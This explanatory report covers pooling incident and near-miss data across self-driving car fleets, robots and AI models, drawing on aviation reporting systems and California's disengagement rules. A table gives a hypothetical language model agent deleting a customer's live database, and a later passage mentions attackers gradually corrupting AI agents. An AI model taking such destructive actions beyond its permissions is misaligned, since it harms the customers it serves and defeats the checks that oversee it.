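# Pooling incident and near-miss data across fleets of vehicles, robots and AI models

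## What can be pooled, and why one fleet's record is too small

Incident pooling combines failure records from several operators so that each can learn from what happened to the others. Commercial aviation has done this for decades. Companies that run self-driving cars, robots or AI models have a similar problem. Their serious failures are rare, each company meets only some of them, and the company that meets a new one often has reasons to keep the details to itself. A shared record could let every company fix a fault after it first occurs at any of them. It could also expose passengers' movements, users' conversations and trade secrets, and a careless or hostile contributor could fill it with false entries.

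How much a pool is worth depends on what goes into it and on how far one operator could get alone.

### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or damage, or one that met a reporting scheme's threshold. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *fleet* is all the vehicles, robots or running copies of a model that one operator has in use, and *exposure* is the amount of use over which events are counted. A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to human control, after a detected failure or for safety. For cars, the automation discussed here is mostly the *automated driving system* (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while engaged, unlike driver assistance, which needs an attentive driver. The examples below cover a car, a robot and a language model agent, which carries out tasks with software tools.

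| | Self-driving car | Warehouse robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | The car hits a cyclist | The robot runs over a worker's foot | The model deletes a customer's live database |
| Near miss | The car brakes hard and stops just short of the cyclist | A safety scanner stops the robot just short of the worker | The model issues the delete command and a permission check blocks it |
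| Fleet | All the driverless taxis one company runs | All the robots one logistics firm runs, in every warehouse | All the running copies of the model that one developer serves |
| Exposure | Miles driven | Hours of operation | Requests answered |
| Disengagement | A test driver takes the wheel as the car drifts out of its lane | A sensor fault halts the robot and a worker steers it by hand | A monitor halts the model and an engineer finishes the task |

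The definition of an incident mentions thresholds because schemes set them differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared definitions of an AI incident in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts both alleged harm and "near harm", while the OECD's definition and the European Union's AI Act cover only harm that has happened. The blocked delete command in the table could therefore enter the database but would fall outside the Act. Sidhu and colleagues also observe that mature high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

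### Four kinds of material

Event counts with exposure are the least detailed data a firm can contribute. An outsider can use a figure such as "eleven collisions in four million miles" to estimate a collision rate, and updated figures to track it, but can't identify causes from them. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that only a few operators of automated cars publish their mileage. One reason is probably that mileage reveals the size and growth of a fleet.

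A scenario description records the road layout, the lighting, and the position and speed of everyone present, independently of the machine that encountered them. Another firm can recreate the scene in a simulator and test how its own software would respond. By sharing the description, the contributor reveals that it encountered the situation and, if the car's response is included, something about how its software behaves.

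Raw recordings contain the most information. A test vehicle stores camera images, radar and laser returns and satellite positions, along with the objects, signs and trajectories that its software inferred from them (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024, *Mutual Benefit*). With both kinds of data, an investigator can often work out whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected the cyclist but misjudged the speed. The same files contain faces, number plates and routes (for a language model, the equivalent is users' conversations). They also contain trade secrets. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve employees of self-driving companies and concluded that a firm's crash and near-crash data contain knowledge about the machine-learning models and infrastructure it uses to improve safety.

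Model updates are the numerical changes that a firm's own data would make to a shared model. Federated learning combines these updates without moving the data, so the shared model may learn to recognize something only one fleet has filmed, such as an overturned truck. Engineers cannot tell from the updates how many incidents occurred or what caused them. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates, even though they look uninformative to a competitor.

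More detailed data is not always more useful to the recipient. Brad Templeton, in *What if teams were forced to contribute robocar incident data?* (about 2018), pointed out that every car has a different arrangement of sensors, so raw logs mostly help the company that recorded them. He proposed converting each event into a simulator model, which takes work but need not reveal the design of a secret sensor. Based on their interviews, Sandhaus and colleagues proposed much the same thing, with shared virtual platforms that encode crash-prone road scenarios and leave out each company's models.

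### The arithmetic of rare events

A fleet that has driven *m* miles without a death could still have a death rate above zero, but its record is evidence against a high one. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is e^(−rm). This chance falls to 5% when *rm* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*m*, because at any higher rate the fleet would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one death.

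In *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated 16,750 deaths on American roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 294 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive without a death before its operator can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the national one. If there is one death, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the distance rises to 465 million miles. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is no worse, an analyst needs about 96 deaths, which means more than nine billion miles if the fleet's rate is close to the current national one.

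Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, reports over 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. So one of the most experienced operators in the field has, after many years, driven slightly less than the distance that even a spotless record would need. (The national rate is also a rough yardstick for city taxis, since it mixes rural highways with urban streets.)

A large fleet can measure how often common events happen without partners. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Waymo's own analysis also covers serious injuries, and reports 95% fewer of those crashes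 than the human benchmark. The statistical case for pooling counts is therefore strongest for deaths and for small operators.

Finding hazards is a better reason to pool data than measuring risk. A car might meet a certain hazard, such as a kind of trailer that the software mistakes for open road, once per 10 million miles on average. The chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − e^(−miles × rate), which is 39% for a fleet with 5 million miles and 86% for a pool with 20 million. Engineers often dismiss a single odd event, so the chance of meeting it at least twice also matters. That chance is 9% for the single fleet and 59% for the pool.

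Suppose the pool consists of four fleets with 5 million miles each. There is an 86% probability that at least one of them has met the trailer, but only about a 2% probability that all four have. Without sharing, some fleets will almost certainly lack knowledge that another fleet very likely has.

Language models accumulate exposure much faster than cars do, because a popular model answers a huge number of requests each day. The bottleneck is detecting harm. If an operator notices only a fraction *d* of harmful events, a clean record over *m* requests bounds the rate at 3/(*dm*), and nobody knows *d* very well. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes incidents that nobody reported. The developer may never learn of harm that appears only in a customer's business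 or in the life of a user who doesn't complain. A pool can help by combining what the developer sees with what its customers see.

### Near misses as evidence

The relative random error in a count of *n* independent events is about 1/√*n*, so it shrinks as the count grows. A rate based on four crashes has an error of 50%, compared with 5% for one based on four hundred near misses. Since near misses far outnumber crashes, a pool that includes them can reach the same precision years sooner.

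The rate of harm equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability that a near miss ends in harm. Counting more near misses improves only the estimate of the first factor. If the probability is uncertain by a factor of two, so is the rate of harm, whether the pool holds four hundred near misses or forty thousand. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) repeats two conditions from earlier research on near-crashes: their causal mechanism should resemble that of crashes, and the frequencies of the two should correlate strongly.

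Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, found encouraging evidence that hard braking correlates with crashes. They compared hard-braking events from cars connected to Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Eighteen times as many segments had hard braking as had crashes. After adjustment for road type, lanes, ramps and similar factors, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states. But the link was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the paper's logarithmic scale uses natural logarithms, a doubling of hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. The braking data also came from one recent month and the crash data from a decade, so the result can concern only lasting features of a place.

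Other studies of ordinary traffic found similar results. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) mapped 59,277 near misses in New York City and found that they correlated with crash frequency better than any other variable in the study, with roughly 1,957 near misses for every crash. Joshi, Bamney and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure*, found that hard braking correlated strongly with crashes, but the ratio between them varied between rush hour, quieter periods and night, and the effect was larger on freeways than elsewhere. Grading events by severity may help. In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), researchers rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes by hand and compared them with crashes and normal driving. They concluded that near-crashes can inform safety models for moderate and high severity,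 but left extreme crashes, where a substitute is most needed, to future work.

Much of this evidence concerns places. A junction where many drivers brake hard is probably dangerous, but we can't infer that a fleet is safer because it brakes hard less often. Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, show how that inference can fail. In a large American study of everyday driving, they found about 16 near-crashes for each severe crash in which one vehicle turned across another's path, and 115 for each in which a driver ran into the vehicle ahead.

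In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 1,150 rear-end near-crashes and 160 turning ones, which by those ratios correspond to ten severe crashes of each type. If an automated system halves the rear-end near-crashes and doubles the turning ones, total near-crashes fall by about a third, from 1,310 to 895, but severe crashes rise from 20 to 25. A safety team that tracked only total near-crashes would wrongly conclude that the system was safer.

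Bärgman and colleagues propose a separate multiplier for each type of scenario, which corrects this error. But the multipliers come from human drivers, and an automated system may avoid near-crashes and severe crashes at different rates, or even reduce one and increase the other. The choice of threshold adds more uncertainty. *Time to collision*, a common measure of closeness, is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes course. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that countless events below 1.5 seconds end safely, and concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Pooled near misses therefore seem useful for finding dangerous situations, but weak evidence of which fleet is safer.

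### Why fleets do not simply add up

Even counts of actual crashes can mislead when they are pooled across fleets. Suppose fleet A has 2 crashes in a million miles and fleet B has 18. The pooled rate is 10 per million, which is far from either fleet's own rate. If A then grows to nine million miles while B stays at one million, and neither fleet's crash rate changes, the pooled rate falls to 3.6 per million. It would be a mistake to read that fall as technical progress.

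Fleets differ in software, sensors, roads, weather, hours of operation and how their staff fill in forms. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison is valid only if the event, the exposure, the operating conditions and the data collection method all match the claim. Data that work well for monitoring often fail this test.

Jang found this problem in the public file of automated-vehicle crashes that US operators must report. When no human is in control, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, the former robotaxi company of General Motors, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" to study driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 therefore gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other operators. Towing data can be just as misleading. In 791 crashes a truck towed away only the automated vehicle, and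 in 159 it towed the other party's. Jang attributes this to fleet operators recovering any car that cannot resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. Crashes while backing up look ten times as prominent among automated cars as among human drivers if every tow counts as a sign of severity, but there are none in that category if only tows of the other vehicle count.

A single fleet also changes over time. Waymo's 270 million miles were driven by a succession of software versions, and the early miles are evidence about today's version only if we assume that later changes made nothing worse.

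Scenarios avoid most of these difficulties because they don't state how often an event happens. A description of a child stepping out from behind an ice-cream van is a valid test for any car, regardless of who recorded it or how many miles their fleet had driven. But some scenarios depend on the car's own behavior. If a truck driver rear-ends a robotaxi that stopped for no visible reason, the robotaxi helped create the situation, and a car with different habits might never face it. The mix of hazards also varies with the driver. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A scenario library built from one kind of driver will therefore have gaps for another. Still, an irrelevant test wastes only some computing time, while a misleading rate can lead a company to deploy an unsafe fleet.

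The 1/√*n* rule assumes independent events, and failures in copies of one model are not independent. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently, but a flaw in one copy of a car's software or a language model is in every copy, and the right trigger can set it off in thousands of places on the same day. If 400 incidents come from only four flaws, each responsible for about a hundred, the error in the rate is closer to 50% than to 5%. For the same reason, reports from ten companies that build on the same model are not ten independent samples. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model should count as one incident or many. A sensible pool would record both the number of distinct failures and the number of times each occurred, along with the model's name and version. Because the copies share flaws, a single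 well-described incident can also be enough to repair all of them.

### Routes to a shared record

Operators have tried or proposed four ways to pool incident and near-miss data. A regulator or other body can collect reports and publish them in a public file. A trusted third party can receive each firm's raw data and return only combined or de-identified results. Encrypted calculation lets firms work out a joint figure, such as a total number of crashes, without revealing their own numbers to each other or to any intermediary. Federated learning trains one shared model by combining updates that each firm computes on its own data, so the recordings never leave the firm.

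## Aviation: confidential reports and pooled flight data

American aviation has both a public file of incident reports and a trusted third party that holds airlines' raw data. The public file grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

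### Reporting to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a voluntary reporting program in 1975. But the FAA fines pilots and suspends their certificates, so few pilots would willingly report their own mistakes to it. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. The union proposed NASA, which studied human error and had no power to punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

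FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone can send in a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. The form has space for a narrative and a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report.

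All other reports stay confidential. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read each one within five working days. They merge reports of the same event and may call the reporter to clarify a detail. They then return the strip as a receipt, delete anything that could identify the people involved, and destroy the original. After that, even NASA cannot trace the report to its writer. Fewer than 20% of reports go into the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

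Reporters get two protections. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish a violation, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of the violation elsewhere, for instance from radar, and then the receipt becomes valuable. The agency can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

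- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have become aware of it.

Pilots who stray into closed airspace by mistake therefore have a good reason to report it to NASA that week, but they would gain nothing by reporting a deliberate entry.

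NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023, and NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates about 126,000 for 2025. Airlines forward about 85% of these from their internal reporting programs, so most employees need to fill in only one form. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

When a report describes a hazard that somebody could fix, NASA sends an alert to the organization responsible. One of the less urgent alerts, number 112 of 2023, concerned a holding pattern, the oval circuit that aircraft fly while they wait, at a radio beacon in the Chicago control center's area. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed different turn directions, so a pilot could have turned one way while the controller expected the other. The FAA's chart office confirmed the discrepancy, alerted the control center and expected to have the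 charts corrected by October 5. Reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. By April 2026 NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280, but nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented.

NASA does not verify the reports, and some are surely wrong or self-serving. The FAA warns that people may report to reduce their blame, and that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. The system can tolerate unreliable reports because an alert is only a request to check. The chart office could compare its two charts without trusting the reporter, and a false report would have wasted only a little of its time.

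### What the airlines pool

Since 2007 airlines have also shared data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, operates it for the FAA. Airlines contribute staff reports and recordings from their aircraft, which they already search for unusual events such as a steep descent near the ground. The FAA adds controllers' reports and radar tracks. At each airline, a committee from the company, the union and the FAA reviews the staff reports. The committee must agree unanimously on whether to accept each one into the protected program, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

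An airline can examine its own flights in full and ask ASIAS for combined figures from all participants, but it cannot look up a competitor's flights. Suppose an airline finds that 6 in every 1,000 of its landings at one airport follow an unstable approach. If the combined figure is 2 in every 1,000, the airline should probably look at its own training or procedures. If it is also 6, the cause is more likely the airport's approach, and the airlines can raise it with the FAA together. The airline can reach either conclusion without knowing which other airlines fly there or how well each one does.

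The law also protects these contributions. Under a Department of Transportation rule, the FAA cannot use recordings from an approved program to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA aggregate data for monitoring trends. A federal statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also limits the disclosure of recordings and staff reports. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) notes that even the board, while investigating 67 deaths, received only high-level, de-identified summaries of airline and controller reports. A later partnership for road-traffic safety copied the ASIAS model, again with MITRE as the intermediary.

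### The European rule

The European Union makes much of its aviation reporting compulsory. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff to report listed types of event that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. Anyone can report other hazards voluntarily, and both kinds of report end up in a central European database.

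National authorities may not record personal details in their databases. An employer may not penalize staff on the basis of a report, and a state may not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that it learned of only through a report, though national criminal law still applies. Neither protection covers willful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility. The American rule gives pilots more protection from the regulator, since a timely report can spare them the penalty even when the FAA has other evidence, but the ASRS waiver does not restrain employers.

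The regulation also requires organizations to act on what they collect. An airline that finds a safety risk in its reports must decide on a remedy, carry it out and check that it works. It must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. NASA, by contrast, can pass on a warning but cannot require the recipient to act on it.

### The Washington collision

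On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines regional jet half a mile from Reagan airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on runway 33, whose approach path crosses the river. According to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to an approach path.

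Almost every system described above contained evidence of the hazard. The NTSB's final report shows how many close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport each system had recorded, and who could see those records.

| Source | Who had access | Encounters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Airline staff reports | The airline, ASIAS | 85 reports, February 2020 to October 2024 |
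| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA, ASIAS | 26 reports, January 2011 to August 2023 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | 90 reports, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| ASRS | The public | 33 reports, 1988 to 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None, October 2019 to February 2025 |
| Airliners' flight recordings | The airline, ASIAS | 5,328 traffic warnings and 78 commands to climb or descend, 2021 to 2024 |
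| Radar tracks | FAA, ASIAS | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height, October 2021 to December 2024 |

The radar figure comes from 944,179 commercial flights into and out of the airport and equals about 13 passes a day. In 85 of all the passes, the two aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The FAA had two systems that could calculate the distance between aircraft, but the NTSB found that the FAA did not routinely aggregate the results from either. It used one mainly to study air traffic efficiency. The other flagged individual encounters for review, about 24 a month around the airport. A reviewer who judges encounters one by one can find each of them tolerable and miss that they keep happening in the same place.

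Close passes were also normal there. A helicopter pilot who reported seeing an airplane could ask for "visual separation" and take over responsibility for avoiding it. Radar tracks do not show whether a pilot has done so, so a planned pass looks the same as a collision avoided by luck. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, adds that controllers came to expect visual separation to work because it often had. On the night of the crash, the helicopter's instructor said twice that the airplane was in sight.

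A comparison of collision-avoidance commands near Reagan and other airports would have been misleadingly reassuring, because it left out the altitudes where the helicopter route met the approach. The equipment issued 13.9 commands to climb or descend per 10,000 airliner flights near Reagan, compared with 21.7 nationally. It withholds these commands below about 1,000 feet to avoid sending an aircraft into the ground, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

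The Army knew the least. It had no program for collecting its helicopters' flight data, because the Pentagon had required one without funding it, and its staff rarely consulted the FAA's data. FAA radar tracks later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of the route, or 49%, had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The Army could have corrected this if someone had told it. Confidentiality and separate databases help explain why the Army did nothing, but they are a poor excuse for the FAA, whose air traffic branch drew up the route and could see the radar tracks and the controllers' reports. According to AIN (2025), Homendy noted that the agency had access to three years of voluntary safety reports and did not act on them.

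Pilots had also described the problem. In April 2024, one told ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the airliner during its landing approach, without any warning from controllers, and suggested better separation between the two kinds of traffic. Other reports described conflicts near runway 33. But the public database held only 33 relevant reports from 36 years, so a reader could easily have thought such encounters were rare. Someone with authority over the route needed to combine the reports, which explained what went wrong, with the radar tracks, which showed that it happened very often.

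Within six weeks of the crash, the NTSB had concluded from the radar counts that the arrangement posed an "intolerable risk" and had issued urgent recommendations, which its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* describes. Better use of the data might not have prevented the other problems that night. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and the helicopter crew missed part of an instruction to pass behind the jet because someone aboard was pressing a transmit key. But if the FAA had moved the route, those problems would probably have been harmless.

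### How well the model fits AI

People who propose incident reporting for AI often point to aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended that governments collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use. But some of what makes reporting work in aviation is hard to reproduce elsewhere, and some of it works imperfectly even in aviation.

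Voluntary reports cannot give true rates. Airline staff reported about 18 close calls with helicopters near Reagan airport each year, while radar tracks show about 4,700 close passes a year, or 260 for every report. Most of those passes were probably legal and unremarkable. If only the 85 closest passes count, there were about 26 a year, and staff may have reported most of them. The reports alone cannot show whether staff reported most of the dangerous passes or only a small fraction.

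Changes in report counts over time are just as hard to interpret. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, received 14,972 reports in 2025 and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June among a group of smaller American operators, and says lower participation may be part of the reason. Similarly, an AI developer that receives fewer complaints can't tell from the count alone whether problems have become rarer or users are reporting fewer of them. To estimate a rate, it needs automatic records of ordinary use, as the FAA needed radar.

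The penalty waiver would not transfer easily to AI companies. ASRS reports come from individuals such as pilots, whose certificates a regulator can suspend. An engineer at an AI company has no such license and is more likely to worry about being fired or sued for revealing confidential information. The European ban on retaliation by employers seems closer to what the engineer would need. The company, which has its own concerns about lawsuits and competitors, would need something more like the legal protections around ASIAS.

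Airlines also have unusually similar machines. They fly certified aircraft from a few manufacturers, so a faulty part at one airline may well be in another airline's aircraft too, and their recorders measure much the same things. Self-driving companies, by contrast, mostly build their own software and choose their own sensors. Businesses that use the same language model are more like airlines that fly the same type of aircraft, with the model's developer as the manufacturer. But a developer can replace a model within months, while an airliner type stays in service for decades, so a report about a model is useful for less time.

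Perhaps the largest difference is that airliners have crews. One report in the ASRS file describes a very close call with a helicopter that the airplane's collision-avoidance equipment never detected. An automatic search of the flight recording for collision warnings would find nothing. NASA learned of the event because a pilot reported it. If a driverless car fails to detect a cyclist, there is no driver to notice, and the near miss may never be recorded unless the cyclist complains. Passengers, remote staff and users can report some of these events, but they usually know less than a pilot about what the machine should have done.

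Detailed logs are the obvious substitute. For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues gathered the views of 23 experts on how to report security incidents involving AI agents. Because such an incident can develop over many steps, they recommend recording the agent's messages, its use of tools and what it reads from and writes to memory. Engineers can search these logs later for a failure that nobody noticed at the time, if they know what to look for and the logs still exist. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short, because an attacker can corrupt an agent gradually and the six months may run out before anyone recognizes the attack.

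## California's disengagement reports and their replacement

California took almost the opposite approach to aviation's. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, made companies report their test failures and published the results each year under the companies' names. Readers soon began using one figure, miles driven per disengagement, to rank the companies. The DMV repealed the scheme on April 28, 2026, and replaced it with reports on more narrowly defined events.

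### What counted as a disengagement

A 2012 California law allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads, and the DMV's testing rules followed in 2014. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode when a technical failure is detected or when safe operation requires it. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains the second case. With a test driver on board, it meant that the driver had to take manual control immediately. In a driverless car, which California has allowed since 2018, it meant that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required deactivation.

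Every company with a testing permit, with or without a driver in the car, had to file an annual report of its mileage and its disengagements, including where and under what conditions they happened. The reports did not cover simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, or anything done under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. The deployment exemption was large. According to the Assembly's briefing, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, and the commercial part of this driving produced no disengagement reports.

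### The last ranking

The final reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in that year, 4.19 million of them without a driver. The California DMV announced the results in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) and warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies." Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, nevertheless compared the companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the source of the figures in the table.

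| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These totals probably exclude driverless tests, since adding the 4.19 million driverless miles to the three companies' miles gives about 8.9 million, nearly all the year's test miles.

Zoox's figure is three times Waymo's. With counts of 20 and 174, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, so something about the two test programs differed, but the table doesn't show whether it was the software, the roads or the instructions to the test drivers. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and Consumer Watchdog called the company's results "unsuccessful" and its planned robotaxi service with Uber frightening. The software may have got worse,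 but harder streets or more cautious test drivers could also explain the fall.

Companies had objected to this use of the reports for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) describes developers' complaints that disengagements were not a relevant or accurate measure of technical progress.

### How the worse car can rank higher

Suppose two firms each test for 100,000 miles, firm A only downtown and firm B only in quiet suburbs. On any given street, A's software makes a dangerous error half as often as B's. Downtown, A's software would make one every 2,000 miles and B's one every 1,000. In the suburbs, A's would make one every 20,000 miles and B's one every 10,000.

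| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the software | 50 | 10 |
| Errors that the driver lets the car correct by itself | 0 | 5 |
| Takeovers because the driver was merely unsure | 150 | 0 |
| Reported disengagements | 200 | 5 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 20,000 |

B appears 40 times better than A, although its software is twice as error-prone. B drives in the suburbs, where errors are ten times rarer, so it makes a fifth as many errors as A. A tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, which quadruples its disengagement count. B tells its drivers to wait to see whether the car recovers, which halves its count.

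Company A can quadruple its figure by telling its drivers to stop taking over when they are only in doubt. The software would be no better, and the tests would be more dangerous. If only 2% of the 150 cautious takeovers prevented a crash, stopping them would lead to three more crashes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for improving it. A company that wants investors and reporters to see a good number has many innocent-looking ways to get one without lying, such as testing new software in another state.

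The definition also let companies judge after a takeover whether it had to be reported. They could leave it out if safe operation had not required it, and they could run a simulation to find out whether the car would have driven safely on its own. Two firms with identical cars, roads and drivers could therefore report different numbers of disengagements.

### Takeovers and crashes

Even if firms counted takeovers consistently, the counts might not predict crashes well. A test driver who takes over adds a disengagement but may prevent a crash, so the more cautious of two firms can have more disengagements and fewer crashes. The link is also hard to test because commercial robotaxis, which had crashes, were exempt from reporting disengagements under their deployment permits. Researchers could therefore compare disengagements with crashes only for test cars, many of which had a driver on board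 whose job was to prevent crashes.

Disengagements also varied widely in seriousness. In October 2021, a test car operated by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the Assembly's briefing, federal investigators found that a diagnostic check had probably mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The automated system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. This disengagement caused a crash, but it would count the same as one where a driver took the wheel because a delivery van looked awkwardly parked.

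Other crashes may involve no disengagement beforehand. The California State Assembly briefing cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also mentions a federal investigation of Cruise that followed complaints about inappropriate hard braking and ended with a software recall. If a car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind, its automated system may have been engaged throughout. Counting hard-braking events might reveal this pattern, which a count of disengagements would miss.

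In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights." It describes them as covering any deactivation, even routine ones. That is broader than the old definition, which suggests that some of the noise came from how companies and the department read the rule. The department also seems to undervalue the descriptions that came with the counts. A note that a car failed to understand a flagger at roadworks could help another company, even if the counts were a poor way to rank companies. Consumer Watchdog made a related argument in 2018, quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, that crash and disengagement reports let outsiders see how far the technology had come.

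### The new reports

The replacement rules depend on the level of automation and on whether the permit is for testing with a driver, driverless testing, or deployment. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but, unlike a Level 4 or 5 car, needs a person in the driver's seat who can take over on request. The table follows the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

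| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles traveled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Only in permit applications, for the previous 12 months |

No permit requires companies to report both system failures and immobilizations for a fully driverless car. The Assembly's briefing, however, gives the impression that every permit holder reports everything except braking events, which only testers report. All three permits also require companies to file crash reports in the format of the federal crash-reporting order.

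A *system failure* is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably performing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The company reports it when a test driver, or the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car, takes over in response. The report gives the time, coordinates and cause, with an explanation that a non-technical reader can follow. A company testing vehicles must report every such failure, and can no longer omit one because a simulation predicted a favorable outcome.

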